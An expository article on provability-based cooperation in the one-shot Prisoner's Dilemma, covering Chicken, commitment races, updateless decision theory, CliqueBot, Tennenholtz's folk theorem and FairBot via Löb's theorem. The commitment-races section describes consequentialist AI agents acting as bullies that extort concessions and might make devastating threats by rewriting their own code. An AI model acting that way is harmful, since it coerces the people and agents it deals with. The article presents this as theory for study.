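# Provability-based cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the problem of commitment races

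## Commitments, commitment races and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Provability-based cooperation lets two computer programs cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which standard theory predicts that both players will defect. Each program receives the other's source code before it moves, searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Much of the theory appears in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which grew out of an April 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. A commitment race arises when each agent gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. Provability-based cooperation bears on this problem because agents that can read each other's code seem to have less need to commit early, though how much less depends on the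 game, the order in which the agents fix their programs, and how much they can compute.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the story behind the game's name, a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. A robber who confesses while the accomplice stays silent goes free, and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), scholars usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the prison story.

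With numbers for how much each player values each outcome, Row's payoff first, the game looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row gets one point more by defecting in either case, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, and by symmetry the same is true for Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone.

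Row can reach this conclusion without any opinion about Column, and even a perfect forecast of Column's move would not change it as long as Row's choice has no bearing on that move. Cooperation can be the better choice only when Column's move depends in some way on Row's. In repeated play it can, because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash made this point to Flood and Dresher, noting that permanent retaliation after a defection can be an equilibrium strategy if the game has no fixed end. A one-shot game has no later rounds, which leads to the view that rational players must both defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a paper on programs that read each other's code, describes this view as broadly held.

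### Chicken and the steering wheel

Swapping the two lowest payoffs turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they crash and each gets 0. A driver who swerves alone gets 1.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

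Neither move dominates now. A driver does better by going straight if they expect the other to swerve (3 against 2), and by swerving if they expect the other to go straight (1 against 0). In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability one half, so they crash one time in four and average 1.5 each.

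Suppose Row pulls off its steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Column can see it. Row can no longer swerve, so Column gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight. If Column responds to what it sees, it will swerve, and Row will get 3. Row gains by giving up one of its own options. But Column could have done the same a moment earlier, and if both throw out their wheels at once, both get 0.

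The chance to commit therefore gives the drivers another game of Chicken, in which each decides whether to throw away the steering wheel. If both keep their wheels and play the half-and-half equilibrium, each averages 1.5. If only one throws the wheel away, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 0. Unlike in ordinary Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the wheel away first wins.

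The same kind of commitment doesn't help Row in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Column's best reply is to defect whatever Row commits to, as it was without a commitment, so Row gets 0 if it commits to cooperate.

### Unconditional and conditional commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling studied moves of this kind in the 1950s. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) describes his central idea as restricting one's own choices in order to change what others expect, and so what they do. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. Merely saying so achieves little, but he could make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can believe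 him. Schelling saw the same effect in foreign aid negotiations, where American officials whom Congress had bound to a position by law could hold it more firmly than officials free to strike the best deal available.

According to the textbook chapter *Strategic moves and commitment*, such a move works only if the opponent can observe it and the player cannot reverse it. A driver who throws away the steering wheel in the dark can no longer swerve, but gives the other driver no reason to swerve, because the other driver cannot see it. An opponent may also refuse to observe, for example by wearing a blindfold. Throwing away the wheel is then pointless because the blindfolded driver will not react to it. However, the blindfold commits its wearer to act on whatever he believed beforehand, and the other driver can respond to that.

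An unconditional commitment binds an agent to an action regardless of what the other agent does or is. The standard example is throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken. A conditional commitment binds an agent to a rule that makes its action depend on the other agent's action, program or commitment, as threats and promises do. Game theorists sometimes reserve the word "commitment" for the unconditional kind, but writers on commitment races use it for both.

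Conditional commitments can lead both players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which unconditional ones cannot. Suppose Row commits to copying Column's move, and Column knows this. Column then chooses between a payoff of 2 (both cooperate) and 1 (both defect), so it cooperates. Row must be unable to break the commitment, since it would gain a point by defecting once Column has cooperated. Row must also learn Column's move before making its own. If both players adopt the copying rule, each waits for the other, and the rules alone do not determine what either will do.

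### The commitment-race problem

Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem and stated it in general form in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment. He argues that consequentialists can want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that commitments made too soon can end in disaster. He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences and gives no weight to how its present options came about. If somebody's past bad behaviour has narrowed those options, the agent does not hold it against them.

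*The Commitment Races problem* calls agents of this sort both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten others when they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. An agent that commits early can therefore control much of what later agents do. In Chicken, it drives straight and the other agent swerves. It can extort concessions from an agent it can seriously hurt, unless that agent has already committed not to yield. When two agents divide a pie, the early one takes the larger share.

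The argument depends heavily on how the responder reacts. Throwing away the steering wheel earns 3 against a driver who swerves on seeing this and 0 against a driver who goes straight regardless. An agent that refuses on principle to reward threats is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, and racing to commit before it does gains nothing.

Early commitment is dangerous because agents may bind themselves while knowing little about each other. Their commitments can then be incompatible. For example, two agents may have committed to punish unfair demands but mean different things by "unfair", and neither can back down. Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents who foresee this problem and weigh the benefit of further thought would commit sooner, and with less knowledge, than is good for them collectively, because committing early gives an advantage. He compares this to the centipede game,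 in which two players take turns and would both profit from letting the game continue, but each has a reason to stop it just before the other does.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an artificial agent could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its own code, that it might establish credibility more easily than people do, and that some such agents might have little to fear from retaliation. These are reasons to expect more racing among machines than among people, but he gives no model or data to support them. He labels his claims "weakly held" and says at the end that he is not certain the problem is big.

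### Why "first" does not mean clock time

Who moves first in a commitment race depends mostly on the order in which agents work out facts about each other, which researchers call logical time, and little on the date. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline while it makes choices, and at any point on that timeline a consequentialist yields to the commitments it has learned of so far.

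Suppose two programs play Chicken. Program A, written a year ago, predicts its opponent's move and makes the best reply. Program B, written this morning, goes straight against every opponent. When they meet, A predicts that B will go straight, so it swerves. B gets 3 and A gets 1. B was ahead in the commitment race even though A was written first, because A's move depended on a fact about B and B would have gone straight whatever A was like.

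B is also a much simpler program than A. Against an opponent that will not yield, A's ability to predict only saves it from a crash, and A's owner might have done better with a program that made no predictions. This is why Kokotajlo sees constant pressure to commit before thinking longer, particularly where other agents can observe one's reasoning and bluffing is impossible.

### Timeless and updateless decision theory

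Part of the discussion of commitment races grew out of decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* gives 2010 as the date of the paper on timeless decision theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were settling the output of the computation it runs, and any other system that runs the same computation will give the same output. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent compares a payoff of 2 for joint cooperation with 1 for joint defection, and cooperates. It ignores the outcomes in which the two moves differ, because one computation cannot give two results. It still updates on its observations and chooses the action that is best given what it has seen.

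An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it received its observations. Wei Dai published the first version of the theory in August 2009 in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and in February 2010 he amended it so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the calculation. Before any input arrives, the agent works out for every policy f

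EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to history E if it adopts f, and U(E) is how much it values that history. It picks the policy f* with the highest total. When an observation X arrives, it does f*(X), with no need for a fresh calculation.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, or $5,050 on average, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that reasons only from having seen heads sees paying as a pure loss, but an updateless agent pays.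 LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on the forum where Dai and Nesov published these ideas, notes that agents following the two most common decision theories refuse on heads but would agree to pay if asked before the toss. Such agents thus have an incentive to rewrite themselves in advance.

A policy amounts to a list of conditional commitments, one for each thing the agent might observe. An agent that becomes updateless adopts the whole list at once, including commitments for situations it has never considered individually. This is what Kokotajlo means when he compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. Some of these commitments protect the agent. According to LessWrong, updateless theories resist simple forms of blackmail and refuse bad bargains in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves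 both with nothing.

An agent that stops updating can do badly in Chicken. Suppose that when it stops, it believes its opponent will read its policy and respond to it. Swerving whenever the opponent has no steering wheel then looks like a bad policy, because the opponent would have a reason to throw its wheel away, leaving the agent with a payoff of 1. Always going straight looks better, because the agent expects the opponent to respond by swerving, which would give the agent 3. But if the opponent started from the same belief and reasoned the same way, both go straight and get 0, and neither can change its policy when it discovers that its belief was false.

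So what the agent knew when it fixed its policy matters a great deal. Real agents can't foresee every logical consequence of what they know, so each has to decide how long to think about game theory and other agents' programs before it commits. More thought should give a better policy, but it may also lead the agent to discover commitments that others have already made.

### From 2009 to 2019

Kokotajlo's post first traced discussion of the problem to 2016, but a later correction moved the date to 2009, the year of Dai's post and of an online exchange about agents that prove to each other what their source code is. The MIRI workshop on programs that cooperate by proof followed in April 2013, and the name "commitment race" appeared in 2019. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* does not discuss such races, so treating its programs as a remedy for them is a connection made in retrospect.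 The connection is still reasonable, because a program that the opponent can read is an observable commitment, and its move can depend on the opponent's own code.

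## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

The simplest way for a program to use its opponent's code is to check whether it is the same as its own. CliqueBot does this, cooperating with exact copies of itself and defecting against every other program. If both players submit CliqueBot in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else. However, they have to submit exactly the same text, and the rules of the game don't specify which text to use.

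### The program game

A program game, or open-source game, starts from an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player's only decision is which program to submit, made without seeing the other player's program. Each program then receives the other's true source code and outputs a move, and the players receive the payoffs the ordinary game assigns to those moves. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) credits the concept to Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) still defines it the same way.

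A program that runs forever never outputs a move, so the rules have to exclude such programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) allows only programs without loops, which always finish. Other versions of the game set a time limit.

A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player would gain by submitting a different one. If Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) is player i's expected payoff when the players submit p₁ and p₂, the pair is a program equilibrium when

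U₁(p₁′, p₂) ≤ U₁(p₁, p₂) for every program p₁′, and U₂(p₁, p₂′) ≤ U₂(p₁, p₂) for every program p₂′.

This is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

Defection dominates in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but DefectBot, the program that always defects, does not dominate in the program game, because the other program reads its code and can respond to it. Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot, but access to source code adds new equilibria.

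### Why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium

CliqueBot follows one rule: if the opponent's source code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect. With the payoffs used earlier, the argument that two CliqueBots form an equilibrium is short:

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.
2. If Column submits some other program instead, Row's CliqueBot finds that the texts differ and defects.
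3. Column then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Either is worse than 2.
4. The game is symmetric, so Row can't gain by switching either.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This is because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate in return.

Several people found this program independently. Howard (1988) called it MIRROR in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and added a note just before printing that Preston McAfee had established the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz found it again in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* named it CliqueBot.

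Howard wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument about rational players. Rapoport suggested that if two fully rational players face the same situation, each can expect the other to reach the same decision, so each is really choosing between joint cooperation and joint defection. Howard replaced the rational players with programs in an imaginary tournament. The programs could not recognise an individual they had met before, but they could read an opponent's code. Howard took the idea of readable code from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (whole numbers that encode their programs) written on their foreheads. Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

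In one of Howard's examples, five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect play a round-robin tournament. Each defector gets 1 point in each of its nine games and scores 9. Each MIRROR gets 2 points from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, and scores 13. MIRROR's advantage comes entirely from playing copies of itself, so a lone MIRROR among nine defectors would score 9, the same as they do.

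### How a program can recognise its own text

CliqueBot has to compare its opponent's code with its own, so it needs a way to refer to its own full text. It can't contain a complete quoted copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

Howard's program consists of a set of instructions followed by a quotation of those instructions. The instructions tell the program to check that the opponent's text begins with exactly the words in the quotation, and that the rest of the text is the same words inside quotation marks. Only an identical text passes both checks. The quotation doesn't have to contain itself, because the program uses it twice, once to check each half of the opponent's text.

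He also wrote a working version in the programming language BASIC. It has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of stored data that repeat the instructions word for word, and a final END line. The program reads the opponent's code line by line. It compares the first 18 lines with the stored lines, compares the next 18 with the stored lines preceded by the word DATA, and then checks for END. At the first mismatch, it prints "Different Program" and stops.

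Programmers call this technique quining. Two general results in mathematical logic serve the same purpose: the diagonal lemma for formulas of arithmetic and Kleene's recursion theorem for computable functions. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues write in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that McAfee expressed his version in terms of recursion theory. Tennenholtz avoided the problem by giving every program access to both submitted texts, so his program can begin with the test "IF P1 = P2". He traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

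### The folk theorem for program games

Two CliqueBots cooperate because each would defect if the other's text were different. Tennenholtz showed that the same kind of threat can support almost any outcome of any finite game, provided each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. In a repeated game, players can punish a deviation in later rounds. These programs play only one round, but they can punish a deviation in that round because they compare texts before acting.

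The exact condition uses each player's threat point,

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ is player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. It is the most that player i can get if the others do their best to hold its payoff down and it makes the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because the other player can defect and the best reply is to defect as well. Tennenholtz proved that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it with some choice of strategies, including random ones, and each player i gets at least vᵢ.

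To build the equilibrium, the players fix a target outcome and all submit the same program. The program lists each player's part in that outcome and, for each player, the strategies the others should use to punish that player. It compares every submitted text with its own. If all of them match, it plays its part in the target outcome. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing player i, who then gets at most vᵢ and so gains nothing by deviating.

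The target can be unfair. Suppose the text has Row always cooperate and Column cooperate with probability ¾. Row then averages 1.5 and Column 2.25. Row would prefer equal treatment, but if it submits any other program, Column's program will defect and Row will get at most 1. The unfair outcome is therefore an equilibrium, just as equal cooperation is.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that Tennenholtz's theorem covers only outcomes in which the players randomise independently. Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved a version for players who can coordinate their random choices. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends the approach to general programs whose owners lose some of their payoff for computation time.

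The folk theorem identifies the possible equilibria but gives the players no way to choose among them. Each target outcome needs its own program text, so choosing a text also means choosing each player's payoff.

### Slepnev's Freaky Fairness algorithm

In 2009 Vladimir Slepnev, who later proved the first result about cooperation by proof search, proposed a program that would settle this choice with a rule of fairness. He called it Freaky Fairness. It applies to games with transferable utility, in which players can pay one another in something they all value equally, such as money. *Freaky unfairness*, a reply to his post, sets out the steps:

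1. For every group of players, calculate its security value, the most that the group can guarantee itself by acting together.
2. Sort the other players into friends, whose source code is an exact copy of Freaky Fairness, and enemies, meaning everyone else.
3. If there are no enemies, play your part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, then make payments so that each player ends up with its Shapley value.
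4. If there are enemies, play your part in holding their combined payoff down to their security value.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint gain. It gives each player the average amount that player adds to the group across every order in which the players could join. Suppose one player can secure $1 alone, another can secure $3, and together they can make $10. The first player adds $1 if it joins first and $7 if it joins second, which averages $4. The second adds $3 or $9, which averages $6.

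Slepnev argued that if every player ran Freaky Fairness, their total payoff would be as large as possible and no group of players could do better by deviating together. Economists call an arrangement with the second property a strong Nash equilibrium. An ordinary Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can do better by deviating alone.

*Freaky unfairness* gives a three-player game in which the claim about groups fails. Each player nominates someone, possibly themselves, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. If each player receives one nomination, nobody gets anything. A player acting alone can't guarantee any money, while any two players together can guarantee $300. The game is symmetric, so each player's Shapley value is $100. But two players can abandon Freaky Fairness, both nominate the same one of them, and split the prize for $150 each, and the third player can't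 stop them.

No other division of the money would solve the problem. If every pair received the $300 it could secure, the three pairs' totals would add up to at least $900. That sum counts each player twice, so the prize would need to be at least $450. In cooperative game theory, this game is said to have an empty core, meaning that no division gives every group at least as much as it could secure. In any such game, some group can always do better by deviating, so no choice of programs would be a strong equilibrium. Slepnev accepted the correction in 2011.

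A weaker claim about his algorithm still holds. A player who deviates alone in the nomination game gets nothing, because the other two share the prize, so everyone running Freaky Fairness is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The stronger claim holds in games where the Shapley value gives every group its security value. If the Shapley value doesn't do this but another division would, a modified program could use that division. The problem never arises with two players, because each gets its own security value plus half of what they gain by working together.

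But even with two players, Freaky Fairness treats any program other than an exact copy as an enemy. A program that followed the same steps but was laid out differently would fail the test, and so would one that used another reasonable definition of fairness.

### Whose text do the players use?

Howard noticed this weakness in his own program. Anyone could add a few spaces to one line, change the matching line of stored data, and get another program that recognised itself but not the original. Programs of each type would then cooperate with each other and defect against other types, even though the types hardly differ. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives the example of an agent written in C++ and another in Python, which defect against each other only because their source code differs. Their owners get 1 each, the same as if they had submitted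 DefectBot.

LaVictoire and colleagues conclude that CliqueBots need "prior coordination beyond the swap of source code". In the program game, the programs can inspect each other, but the players must agree on a text before they submit anything. The game's rules don't specify how they reach that agreement.

Several changes make the test less strict. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that two programs could differ in everything else. Howard suggested this partly to answer the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs as kin. A program could instead carry a list of opponents to cooperate with, but LaVictoire and colleagues note that two programs would then cooperate only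 if their programmers had anticipated each other.

A program could avoid comparing texts by predicting its opponent's behaviour. The obvious method is to simulate the opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Howard found that simulation works when a program on a fast computer forecasts the move of a program on a slow one and copies it. The slow program then gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it does best by cooperating. This requires one program to have more computing power than the other. Searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate also avoids comparing texts, and it can work between programs with equal computing power.

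Looser tests help only when two players want the same outcome but have written it down differently. Suppose Row and Column each prepare a text of the kind Tennenholtz described. Row's text has Column always cooperate and Row cooperate with probability ¾, and Column's text reverses the roles. If the submitted texts differ, both programs defect.

| | Column submits Row's text | Column submits Column's text |
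|---|---|---|
| **Row submits Row's text** | 2.25, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| **Row submits Column's text** | 1, 1 | 1.5, 2.25 |

Both players would rather match than not, but each prefers to match on its own text. Suppose Row can publish its text and commit to submitting it before Column chooses. Column then gets 1.5 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so it submits Row's text and Row gets 2.25. Column could gain in the same way by committing first, but if both commit to their own texts at the same time, each gets 1. This contest is a commitment race. Tennenholtz did not discuss it, but it follows from his construction. It cannot arise within the program game itself, because the players submit simultaneously, but they still face it when they try to agree on a text beforehand.

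## FairBot: cooperation from mutual proof search

FairBot cooperates if and only if it proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Unlike CliqueBot, it doesn't need its opponent to have the same text. Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers have never been in contact and use different programming languages. The proof that they cooperate depends on Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

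### Predicting a program without running it

Two programs that simulate each other never finish, because each simulation needs a result from the one inside it. A proof avoids this regress because it can establish what a program does without running it. For example, a program might double an enormous whole number and cooperate if the result is even. The calculation could take years, but the program will obviously cooperate, because twice any whole number is even.

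A formal proof is a finite text in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. A program can therefore search for a proof of the statement it needs without running its opponent, by going through all possible texts one by one and stopping when it finds a proof.

If the program stops searching at some maximum proof length, it always finishes. Much of the theory ignores this limit to keep the mathematics simple. LaVictoire and colleagues give their programs an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a proof of any length exists. Below, "FairBot" refers to this idealised version unless a limit is mentioned. Versions with a large enough limit behave as the idealised ones do when they play each other.

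### FairBot and its origins

FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. This rule can mention FairBot itself because a program can refer to its own code by quining, as CliqueBot does.

The idea comes from Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it. In *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), he set readers two puzzles. The first was about a program that searches for a proof that it will return 1, then returns 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. The second was about two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of which cooperates if it finds a proof that both will make the same move. Slepnev thought the first program would return 1 and the other two would cooperate. He had been studying the subject for only four days and warned that his proof was probably wrong or incomplete, but he later thanked readers for checking it.

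Patrick LaVictoire credited the 2010 post with the algorithm "we now call FairBot" when he announced *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* in June 2013. The programs in the post differ slightly from FairBot because they look for a proof that the two moves match, while FairBot looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates. The 2014 paper credits the theorem that two FairBots cooperate to *Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games*, an unpublished draft that Slepnev wrote in 2012.

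In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call their version of FairBot DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"). It searches only for proofs of up to k characters. They describe asking a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, at several talks, what two of these programs would do when playing each other. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

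The most common reason was that a proof seemed to need infinite length, because it would have to show that the second program finds a proof that the first finds a proof, and so on. Several readers of Slepnev's post thought that his first program would return 0 for much the same reason. The simulating programs do have this regress, but proofs avoid it because a finite proof can use a sentence that refers to itself.

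### Provability and Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction (if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every whole number). Numbers can encode programs and their calculations, so PA can express facts about what programs do. Numbers can also encode proofs in PA, so "some number encodes a proof of P" is itself a statement of arithmetic, written □P and read as "P is provable".

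P and □P are different statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* illustrates this with the sentence behind Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which asserts its own unprovability. PA can't prove this sentence, but one can see from outside PA that it is true. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked about the reverse case, a sentence that asserts its own provability. Löb showed that PA does prove such a sentence, and his answer led to a more general theorem:

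If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The arrow means "if … then", so □P → P means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every statement P. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only when it can prove P itself. For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent PA therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

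The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves P, then PA also proves □P, because checking a proof is a calculation that PA can carry out.
- PA proves that if P → Q and P are both provable, so is Q. One can join the two proofs and add a line.
- PA proves □P → □□P, which is the first fact established within PA.

It also uses the diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what quining does for programs. Suppose that PA proves □P → P. The argument then goes as follows:

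1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence Ψ that PA proves equivalent to □Ψ → P. In words, Ψ says "if this sentence is provable, then P".
2. Suppose that Ψ is provable. Then □Ψ → P is provable, because it is equivalent to Ψ. □Ψ is also provable, by the third fact. Together these make P provable. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □Ψ → □P.
3. PA proves □P → P by assumption. Combining this with step 2, it proves □Ψ → P.
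4. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so PA proves Ψ.
5. By the first fact, PA therefore proves □Ψ.
6. From steps 3 and 5, PA proves P.

The theorem solves Slepnev's first puzzle. Let P be "this program returns 1". The program returns 1 if it finds a proof of P, so PA can prove □P → P from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the program finds a proof and returns 1. Slepnev, under the user name Cousin it, wrote out this argument in twelve steps on a wiki page also titled *AI cooperation in practice*. The steps follow the proof of Löb's theorem and add a length limit wherever the program searches for a proof.

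Critch and colleagues admit that this explanation may feel unsatisfying, because Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to the programs. They conjecture that a more direct proof exists. Its first line would be the claim that it is a proof of P. It would follow that P is provable and then, by □P → P, that P holds. They leave open whether such a proof is logically possible.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

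Suppose two people write FairBots separately. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Every line of the following proof, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is provable in PA.

1. **□A → B and □B → A.** If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second one cooperates, and vice versa. PA can prove this from the two programs' code.
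2. **(□A and □B) → (A and B).** This combines the two halves of line 1. If there is a proof that each program cooperates, both do.
3. **□(A and B) → (□A and □B).** A proof that both programs cooperate can easily be turned into a proof that either one does.
4. **□(A and B) → (A and B).** This follows from lines 2 and 3. If there is a proof of mutual cooperation, there is mutual cooperation.
5. **A and B.** Line 4 has the form □P → P, with "A and B" as P, so Löb's theorem gives P.

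By line 5, PA proves that both programs will cooperate. The first FairBot's search therefore finds a proof of B, and the second's finds a proof of A. Both cooperate, and each player gets 2.

Line 4 shows only that the programs would cooperate if there were a proof that they cooperate, which the people who guessed mutual defection could have accepted. Löb's theorem implies that this proof exists. Neither program has to wait for the other to finish its search, because the proof follows from their code and exists whether or not anyone has found it.

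If the two FairBots have the same code, A and B are the same statement, so line 1 is enough to apply Löb's theorem. The 2014 paper calls this a "tidy logical accident" and gives the longer version to show that the programs don't have to be identical.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

The argument for cooperation uses only the fact that FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates. FairBot also defects if it doesn't find such a proof. So if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, FairBot cooperates only when its opponent does, and it never gets the payoff of 0 that comes from cooperating with a defector.

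It follows that two FairBots are in a program equilibrium. Suppose Column replaces its FairBot with some other program. If Row's FairBot still cooperates, Column's new program must also cooperate, and Column gets 2 as before. If Row's FairBot defects, Column gets at most 1. Column can't gain in either case, and by symmetry neither can Row.

FairBot can still miss a chance to cooperate. Critch and colleagues point out that the opponent's cooperation has to be legible, meaning that FairBot can verify it. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complicated for FairBot's search to find a proof, FairBot defects. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it 3.

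### Different languages and different formal systems

The five-line proof needs only the two statements in line 1, which describe what the programs do, so it doesn't depend on the programs' texts. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard's and McAfee's versions of CliqueBot would defect against each other even if some interpreter could run both, whereas a FairBot in BASIC would cooperate with a FairBot specified in recursion theory.

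In *Loebian cooperation version 2* (2012), part of the draft for his planned paper, Slepnev tried to specify what such programs need to have in common. He describes a set of programs that meet two conditions. First, whenever one of them cooperates with an opponent, the opponent cooperates back. Second, there is a short proof that the program will cooperate with any opponent if a proof within a certain length shows that the two will make the same move. Any two programs in the set cooperate with each other and form an equilibrium. The result depends on a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length, which the draft states but doesn't prove.

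The two FairBots don't need to use the same formal system. Suppose the first searches for proofs in a theory T₁ and the second in a theory T₂, and PA can prove that both theories include everything that PA proves. If PA proves "A and B", then T₁ proves B and T₂ proves A, so both programs cooperate. PA can prove this implication, which is □(A and B) → (A and B) as before, where the box still means provability in PA. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". T₁ and T₂ then prove it too, so both searches succeed.

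The two theories can even contradict each other. PA+1 adds to PA an axiom saying that PA is consistent, while PA+¬Con(PA) adds one saying that PA is inconsistent. The 2014 paper notes that a FairBot using one of these theories will cooperate with a FairBot using the other. They need only what the theories have in common, and both include PA. Slepnev's 2010 proof for two programs handled different proof systems in a similar way, by counting a statement as proved only if both systems proved it.

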